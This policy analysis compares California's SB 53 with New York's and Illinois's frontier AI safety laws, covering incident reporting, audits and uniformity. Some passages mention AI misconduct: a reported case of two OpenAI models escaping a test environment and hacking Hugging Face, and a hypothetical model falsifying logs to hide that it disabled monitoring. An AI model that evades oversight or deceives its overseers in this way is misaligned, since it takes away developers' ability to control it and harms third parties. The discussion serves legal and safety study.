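# Should other US states copy California's SB 53? The debate over uniform frontier AI rules

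## What SB 53 requires and which states have followed it

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It works mainly through disclosure. The companies that build the largest models must publish how they manage the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, follow those published plans, and report serious incidents to the state. New York rewrote its own law to match SB 53 in March 2026, and Illinois enacted another version in July.

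Some politicians, companies and advocates want other states to enact the same text, so that developers can comply with every state's law by doing one set of work. Others regard the text as a minimum and want states to add to it, above all with outside audits. A third group wants a single federal rule to replace the state ones. Much of this disagreement depends on what the three statutes contain, which commentators, including law firms, sometimes get wrong.

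### Whom the law covers

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. That total includes later rounds of training that refine the model.

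Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the revenue test also exempts a start-up with billions in venture capital, a very powerful model and few paying customers from most of the duties.

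The law concerns "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
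- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover the risk of an AI-assisted attack that would injure 40 people and destroy $900 million of property. It also leaves out harm from information already available elsewhere in similar form and the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Discrimination, fraud against individual consumers, and harm to children who use chatbots are mostly matters for other laws.

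### What developers must do

SB 53's central requirement is that each large frontier developer write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

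Under SB 53, a company that violates its own published framework breaks the law, but the statute does not set how safe a model has to be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. This gives companies some reason to promise less, which the statute discourages mainly by making their frameworks public.

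SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

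Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights, if death or bodily injury results;
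- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Even if thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, traced the injury requirement to a last-minute amendment and argued that the law now documents harm after the fact instead of providing early warning. That is mostly right, but it overlooks the deception clause, which does not require an injury. That clause may become the most important one, given how often models behave deceptively in testing.

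Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This requirement is one of the stronger parts of the law, since a company may run a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish anonymized figures on incidents each year.

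The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues and shows that protected reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

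Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that fail in their duties to publish and report.

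SB 53 does not give the state power to block a model's release, and it does not require an outside audit. The Office of Emergency Services cannot add to the law by regulation, because its only rulemaking power is to recognize federal standards as equivalent. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

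### How New York came to copy it

New York started with a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), from State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It passed both houses on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. In that form, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, regardless of revenue. It also covered knowledge distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

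The bill then went half a year without a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul, while parts of the technology industry campaigned against it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like this one. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bought Google ads against the bill that ran more than six million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, attacked Bores during his campaign for Congress.

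In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with SB 53's language, almost word for word. Issie Lapowsky first reported the proposal in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an ...*, citing two anonymous sources, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed it with people who had seen the document. Hochul had unusual leverage because a New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators did not agree to changes.

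It is hard to establish how much the lobbying influenced Hochul. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the political fund had scared the governor, and Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations have no influence on her decisions. Bores, on the other side, co-hosted a fundraiser that raised about $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the negotiators felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community". But Hochul went further toward California's wording than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, which preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, according to Lapowsky's sources.

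Hochul gave two reasons of her own. In her approval message, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). When she signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, she called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

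The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with a new one. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the training-cost test, the distillation clause, and a requirement that developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%. The June bill had required developers to report theft of model weights whenever it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The amendment instead adopted California's definition, which requires death or injury.

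The swap strengthened some parts of New York's law. The June bill set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's is more than 50. The swap also added the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

New York legislators negotiated some of their own proposals back into the law. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and pay the state's costs of administering the law.

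Gounardes called the outcome "the strongest law in the country", while the San Francisco Public Press judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in their effect. The newspaper's assessment is more accurate for the duties that start in January 2027. Gounardes's better argument is that S. 8828 creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. California's agency has no such power. If the New York office uses it, the state's law could become substantially different from SB 53 without another vote by the legislature.

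New York's RAISE Act does not require an outside audit, though commentators disagree on this point, and the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* listed audits among the act's obligations. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that Gounardes introduced in March 2025 did require a yearly independent audit, and it protected employees who raised concerns. Both provisions were gone by the time the bill passed in June, months before Hochul's intervention, and the amendment did not restore them. The San Francisco Public Press reported that late changes to California's SB 53 also removed third-party audits.

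### Illinois and the remaining states

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act borrows its definitions, ten framework topics and most of its whistleblower section from California's SB 53, and its 72-hour deadline, higher fine for repeat violations and ownership filing from New York's law.

Unlike the other two laws, this one requires a yearly audit, in a clause that repeats much of the wording New York dropped in 2025. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure section. The developer then has 30 days to publish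 a summary and a redacted copy. The audit does not assess whether the models are safe, and the value of such audits is disputed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
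| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Administering agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Rulemaking power | Only to recognize equivalent federal standards | General, including additional reporting duties | No general power in the act |
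| Whistleblower rules | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Ownership filing and fees | None | Filing every two years, plus a share of costs | Yearly filing, plus a share of costs |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

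As the whistleblower row shows, SB 53 and Illinois's act both provide for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, in nearly the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a common reference, wrongly presents these provisions as going beyond California's law. The firm is right that New York's act has no whistleblower section.

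All three laws also contain a federal equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet some state duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognized.

The template has spread less beyond these three states. In October 2025 the law firm ZwillGen (2025) noted that some states were considering parallel bills on frontier models. Nine months later, Davis Wright Tremaine still counted Illinois as only the third state with a comprehensive law of this type. Both states that followed California changed its text, moving toward shorter deadlines and higher fines. Pritzker presented the Illinois Act as a substitute for federal action. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling.

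## The case for matching state laws, and whether they set a national standard

Most supporters of matching state laws say they would prefer a single federal law. Congress has not passed one, so they want the large states to enact the same rules and create something close to a national standard. The Daily Herald described the Illinois Act as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". OpenAI has promoted the idea most actively. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has supported the same three state laws, but for different reasons.

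### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from the states

OpenAI's campaign began as a request for relief from state rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom to treat some developers as already compliant with California's requirements. A developer would qualify by signing the European Union's AI Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have complied almost from the first day, whatever California went on to require.

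In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. It argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while American ones slowed down to obey them, and that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The point about small companies is a weak objection to SB 53, which exempts them from most of its duties. OpenAI also wanted California to create a model for other states, and that became its main strategy.

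By May 2026, Lehane was telling Politico that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", an approach he calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said every state should adopt three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that further additions would bring "policy creep", making the laws harder to enforce and diverting developers' resources from safety work. He also wanted states to leave national security testing to federal experts with access to classified systems. This makes sense because a state emergency agency is poorly placed to judge whether a model could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons.

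The California and New York laws do not include everything on Lehane's list, since neither requires audits. He also conceded that state laws "will not all be identical". OpenAI is therefore asking for shared core requirements that can expand, rather than identical laws.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that, without a legal requirement, a company racing its rivals has a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a mandate for everyone removes the advantage of doing so. This is a good argument for SB 53, but it does not require many states to act, because one law that reaches every competitor is enough.

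Anthropic also wanted more detail about tests and safeguards, attention to powerful models that the computing threshold might miss, and authority for regulators to update the rules. In 2026 Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the stricter Illinois Act. Requests from Anthropic and other groups shaped amendments that clarified who may conduct audits and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI calling the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". OpenAI had earlier pressed Hochul to match California's law instead of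 exceeding it, according to Terms.Law (2026). It had also supported another Illinois bill that would have shielded AI labs from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane later described its blanket support for that bill as an oversight and said OpenAI had never backed the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

One explanation is that OpenAI cares more about predictable rules than about keeping them as light as SB 53. A less charitable one is that it endorses whatever it expects to pass. Its conduct since then fits the first explanation somewhat better. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.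 OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments, Forkast (2026) reported.

These requests may also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" against newer competitors, but added that the protections might also be necessary.

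Neither company still argues that states should copy SB 53 as it stands. Hochul's rewrite of New York's bill came closest to copying it.

### How a federal standard could satisfy the states

SB 53 grants a small part of what Lehane requested in 2025, on stricter terms. Its federal equivalence clause, in the statute text published by Counsel Stack, works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must address catastrophic risk, and its incident reporting rules must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
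2. A developer declares to the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. While it meets that standard, the developer counts as complying with California's incident reporting section.
4. If it breaches the federal standard, it also breaches California law.

A developer gets no credit under this clause for signing the EU code, or for signing a federal agreement without meeting a recognized standard. Because guidance documents can qualify, a developer could make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself by relying on it. California could then enforce that guidance even though federal officials could not.

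New York's clause, too, covers only incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a developer using the federal route to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

The Illinois clause is broader, since a federal standard can also satisfy the duties on frameworks and audits. But the standard qualifies only if it requires comparable third-party audits. If Congress passed a strict incident reporting law without audits, California and New York could accept it, but developers would still have to file separately in Illinois.

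Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that the clauses give state officials broad discretion over what qualifies. The law firm also expects the clauses to make courts less likely to find that a future federal law displaces the state laws by implication.

None of the three clauses lets a developer comply with one state's law by complying with another's. New York and Illinois expressly make their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. A clause that accepted a report already filed in another state would save a company's compliance staff more work than a shared definition of catastrophic risk. States that want uniform rules could add such a clause without weakening any safety requirement.

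### How one state's rule becomes national

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described how state rules spread. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, carmakers wanted to keep selling there, and the limits spread. Vogel called this the California effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributed the European Union's similar influence on world markets to five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, targets that cannot escape the rules by moving, and products that companies cannot cheaply vary from place to place.

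Frontier AI fits the last two conditions well. A developer trains a model once and publishes one framework on one website, which people in any state can read. Moving its headquarters would do little to help a developer avoid regulation, since New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Frontier AI fits the other conditions less well. California is a huge market, but SB 53 is fairly mild, and the agency that receives the reports has almost no power to write rules.

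In an early example of this effect, Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025. According to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), it was the first major technology company to do so. The company wrote that the law prevents developers from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. Anthropic and several competitors had published similar documents voluntarily before the law, but SB 53 made the practice compulsory, which benefits people in every state.

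When several states regulate the same document, the strictest requirement determines what goes into it. New York requires more detail in frameworks than California does, so a developer will probably write one detailed framework for everyone. Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, and developers have little reason to publish another version that isn't. From 2028, people across the country will also be able to read the audit reports that Illinois requires, even if no other state mandates an audit.

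Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide. This is broadly right, but the same reasoning would apply to California alone. Each additional copy of the law adds less if California's version already leads developers to comply nationwide.

Some parts of SB 53 do not spread this way. Incident reports are confidential and go to agencies in the states that require them, so officials elsewhere may never see one. Whistleblower rules are local too, because state employment law generally protects people who work in the state. An engineer in a developer's Seattle office may have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a violation of the company's framework. Copying SB 53 would therefore add the most in states where developers employ safety staff.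 New York would be an obvious candidate, but its act has no whistleblower section.

### Conflicting and cumulative duties

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party Audits*, describe the same three laws that Davis Wright Tremaine examined as an "emerging patchwork". How much a patchwork matters depends on whether obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Illinois, for example, requires developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model is deployed plus five years. If another state required developers to delete those reports after one year, they could not comply with both laws.

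The existing laws add to one another's requirements without contradicting them. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and a detailed framework also meets the requirement in a state that asks for a general one. New York and Illinois let developers redact published documents where another federal or state law requires it, which removes one likely source of conflict. The remaining burden is duplicated paperwork and some extra fees for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

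Suppose all three reporting duties are in force, and a developer uses a frontier model to write code in several offices, including one in New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has falsified logs to hide that it switched off part of the company's monitoring. The model did this outside any test designed to provoke such behavior, and the engineers conclude that the incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It meets the deception clause in all three laws.

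| Deadline | Who receives the report | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 March, 9 a.m. | The police or another appropriate authority | 24 hours, only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours |
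| Tuesday, 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

The developer can send nearly the same report to all four offices, because each state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. All three laws let the company amend its report as it learns more. A sensible legal team would write one report by Thursday and send it to every office, so California would probably get its copy 12 days early because of the other states' deadlines. That is a modest improvement on SB 53 alone, and it came from states that changed California's text.

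If the developer in this example had used the model only in California, however, New York's law would probably not have applied.

### What a fourth copy would add

If another state enacted SB 53 word for word, the public would learn almost nothing new, since developers already have to publish the same documents. But the state would gain its own right to receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and its attorney general could sue.

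The most valuable part of a matching state law is probably the additional enforcer. California's attorney general, the sole enforcer of SB 53, may have other priorities or hesitate to sue important local employers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* described Illinois as adding the attorney general of "a third major blue state". A Republican-led state would arguably add more than another Democratic-led state would, because its attorney general would answer to different voters and donors.

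Higher penalties matter less. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer that failed to report one incident in all three states would risk up to $3 million in total for first violations, or $7 million if it had violated each law before. A fourth state with California's limit would add $1 million. Even $7 million is only 1.4% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading labs.

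A copy could also stay in force if another state repealed its law or a lower court struck it down. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal appeals circuits, and a ruling in one does not bind the others. Copies would help less if the Supreme Court held that the disclosure rules violated free speech, or if Congress overrode them, because all the identical laws would probably become unenforceable.

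Finally, more copies could give Congress a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that states serve as test beds and that building on their approaches could speed up national legislation. The law firm Akerman sees the "intentionally modest" design of the Illinois Act as a path to national standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* expects either a patchwork or a de facto standard to eventually push the federal government to act, which suggests that states need not match their laws exactly for this purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) considers the law too weak and too hard to update for Congress to adopt. If that is right, each new copy would make a poor model appear more widely accepted.

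A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation objects more broadly to states taking up national issues because Washington has not. It warns that if 50 states keep testing the limits of their authority, the result will be "jurisdictional squabbles at a minimum". For frontier AI, this objection applies to SB 53 itself as much as to further copies, though states with identical laws would have less to dispute.

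An exact copy of SB 53 would place little extra burden on developers. It would burden the state more, because it would need staff who can understand a report about a frontier model, and such people are scarce. Each new agency would also hold sensitive accounts of how models got around their safeguards, giving thieves another target.

States that copy SB 53 would also copy its gaps. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which may not cover the Hugging Face hack. Unless the hack injured someone or caused catastrophic damage, it would count only if it met the deception clause. A state that enacted the same definition would also leave it unclear whether developers must report such a hack.

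### How identical laws drift apart

The federal Clean Air Act lets other states adopt California's car emissions standards only if they copy them exactly. No such rule exists for frontier AI, so even states that start with the same text can end up with different rules.

Amendments are the most obvious way for the laws to diverge. If California adopted the monitoring requirement that OpenAI proposed in August, New York and Illinois would keep their existing text until their own legislatures acted. The three states will also receive advice on different schedules, and nothing requires the agencies advising them to recommend the same changes. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to definitions every year, New York's new office will start recommending changes in January 2028, and the Illinois agency will follow a year later.

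Regulators can also add requirements without a new law. New York's office could make rules requiring post-incident information or requiring that frameworks be sent to it, both of which the act mentions as examples.

States could enforce the laws differently even if the text never changed. In the example of the falsified logs, officials in Illinois might decide that the model's conduct "materially increased catastrophic risk" while officials in New York disagreed. Courts in one state do not have to follow another state's reading of the same phrase. The Uniform Commercial Code, which states enacted to align their business laws, lists uniformity among its purposes, and judges can rely on that when interpreting it. The New York and Illinois acts have no similar provision.

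Most of this drift would add duties without creating conflicts between states, so developers could still comply everywhere by following the strictest version. But that gives the strictest state considerable power over the rest. If New York's office required developers to publish an account of every critical safety incident, people in all 50 states could read it, including states whose legislatures had deliberately copied California's confidentiality rule.

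## The case for states going beyond SB 53

If the strictest state sets the terms for everyone, one legislature can raise the standard for the whole country. People who regard SB 53 as a starting point want states to use that power. California's lawmakers wrote in the act's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", in a remark quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

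### What the safety groups want

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors every year. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so those two groups were already settling for less when they backed SB 53.

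The Secure AI Project went on to help shape the Illinois Act. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, called that law "a huge step forward" in an interview for *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). But he pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release a dangerous model. He wants outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release.

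Americans for Responsible Innovation says SB 53 lacks four things: a systematic way to check compliance, minimum standards, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers. Under SB 53, a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law would not require the company to reduce such a risk even if it found one in a model already on the market. The group wrote this as a warning to Congress, and its concern about updating the rules applies less to states, since California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend its own law fairly quickly.

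Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

Critics of SB 53 agree less about whether state laws should be uniform. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework, and accepts that a patchwork may result. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, likes that SB 53 is light-touch and doubts that states could administer anything much more complicated. He expects that most of the AI safety community would support, or at least stop opposing, a federal law that preempted only the three state frontier laws and replaced them with strong federal versions. On that view, differences between state laws are worth having mainly until Congress passes a better law.

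AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This reason for adding rules slowly is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute, but a weaker one against audits of a company's own framework, which the company can update whenever it likes.

### What SB 53's first year showed

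SB 53 has made companies publish frameworks but has not ensured that they are good. Bullock's example is xAI, whose founder Elon Musk often warns that superintelligence could end humanity. The company complies by publishing a document that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. Its competitors typically publish much more, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to require the same of xAI.

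Published promises do give outsiders something to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI broke a promise and, because of SB 53, may also have broken the law. The alleged breach was easy to spot because anyone can notice a missing document, but it would be much harder to catch a company that skipped an internal test it had promised to run.

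Incident reporting did worse, because state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener blamed Newsom's decision to veto the earlier bill and sign a narrower one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the Hugging Face hack, the best known of these, fell below the threshold, many of the others probably did too. The state's first incident statistics, due in 2027, could therefore show few incidents even if many occurred.

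California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nonetheless subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. Weak safeguards violate SB 53 only if a company promised better ones or misled people about them. General laws on negligence and unfair business practices have no such limit, so a win for Bonta would not necessarily show that SB 53 works.

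Without audits, enforcement depends heavily on insiders, and the legislature also weakened their protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. In July 2025 the bill still covered employees and contractors, according to the Assembly committee, while the final text protects only risk staff. Other California law already protects employees who report violations, Bullock notes, so the gap mostly concerns dangers that break no law. A product engineer who reported a reckless but legal training run might have little protection.

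*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, evaluates SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It recommends that California build up the field of outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. By that standard, SB 53 had a mixed first year, because its reporting rule did not cover the incident that most changed the debate.

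### Illinois's audits as the main experiment

From January 2028, the Illinois Act requires developers to pay for yearly audits that are "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", carried out by auditors with "demonstrated competence". In financial accounting, such phrases refer to a large body of professional rules, but frontier AI has nothing comparable yet.

The technology industry's main objection was the lack of auditing standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, Dougherty reported. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature.

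The NYU Stern Center replied that auditors and developers have until 2028 to work out methods, and that a legal requirement will speed this up. It added that the audit is limited in scope because the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. If a framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, an auditor can check that the test came first by comparing the two dates. This requires access and some technical skill, but not a theory of AI safety.

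This reply works only for precise frameworks. The Center itself quotes the sentence "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find a company had violated, because the company only said it might do this. Audits therefore give developers another reason to write vaguely, and a company with a framework like xAI's could have the easiest audit. A state that wanted useful audits would probably have to regulate the content of frameworks as well. New York's new office might do this through its rulemaking power, although Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can do it with much precision.

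California has begun to build some of what TechNet says is missing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for recognizing independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

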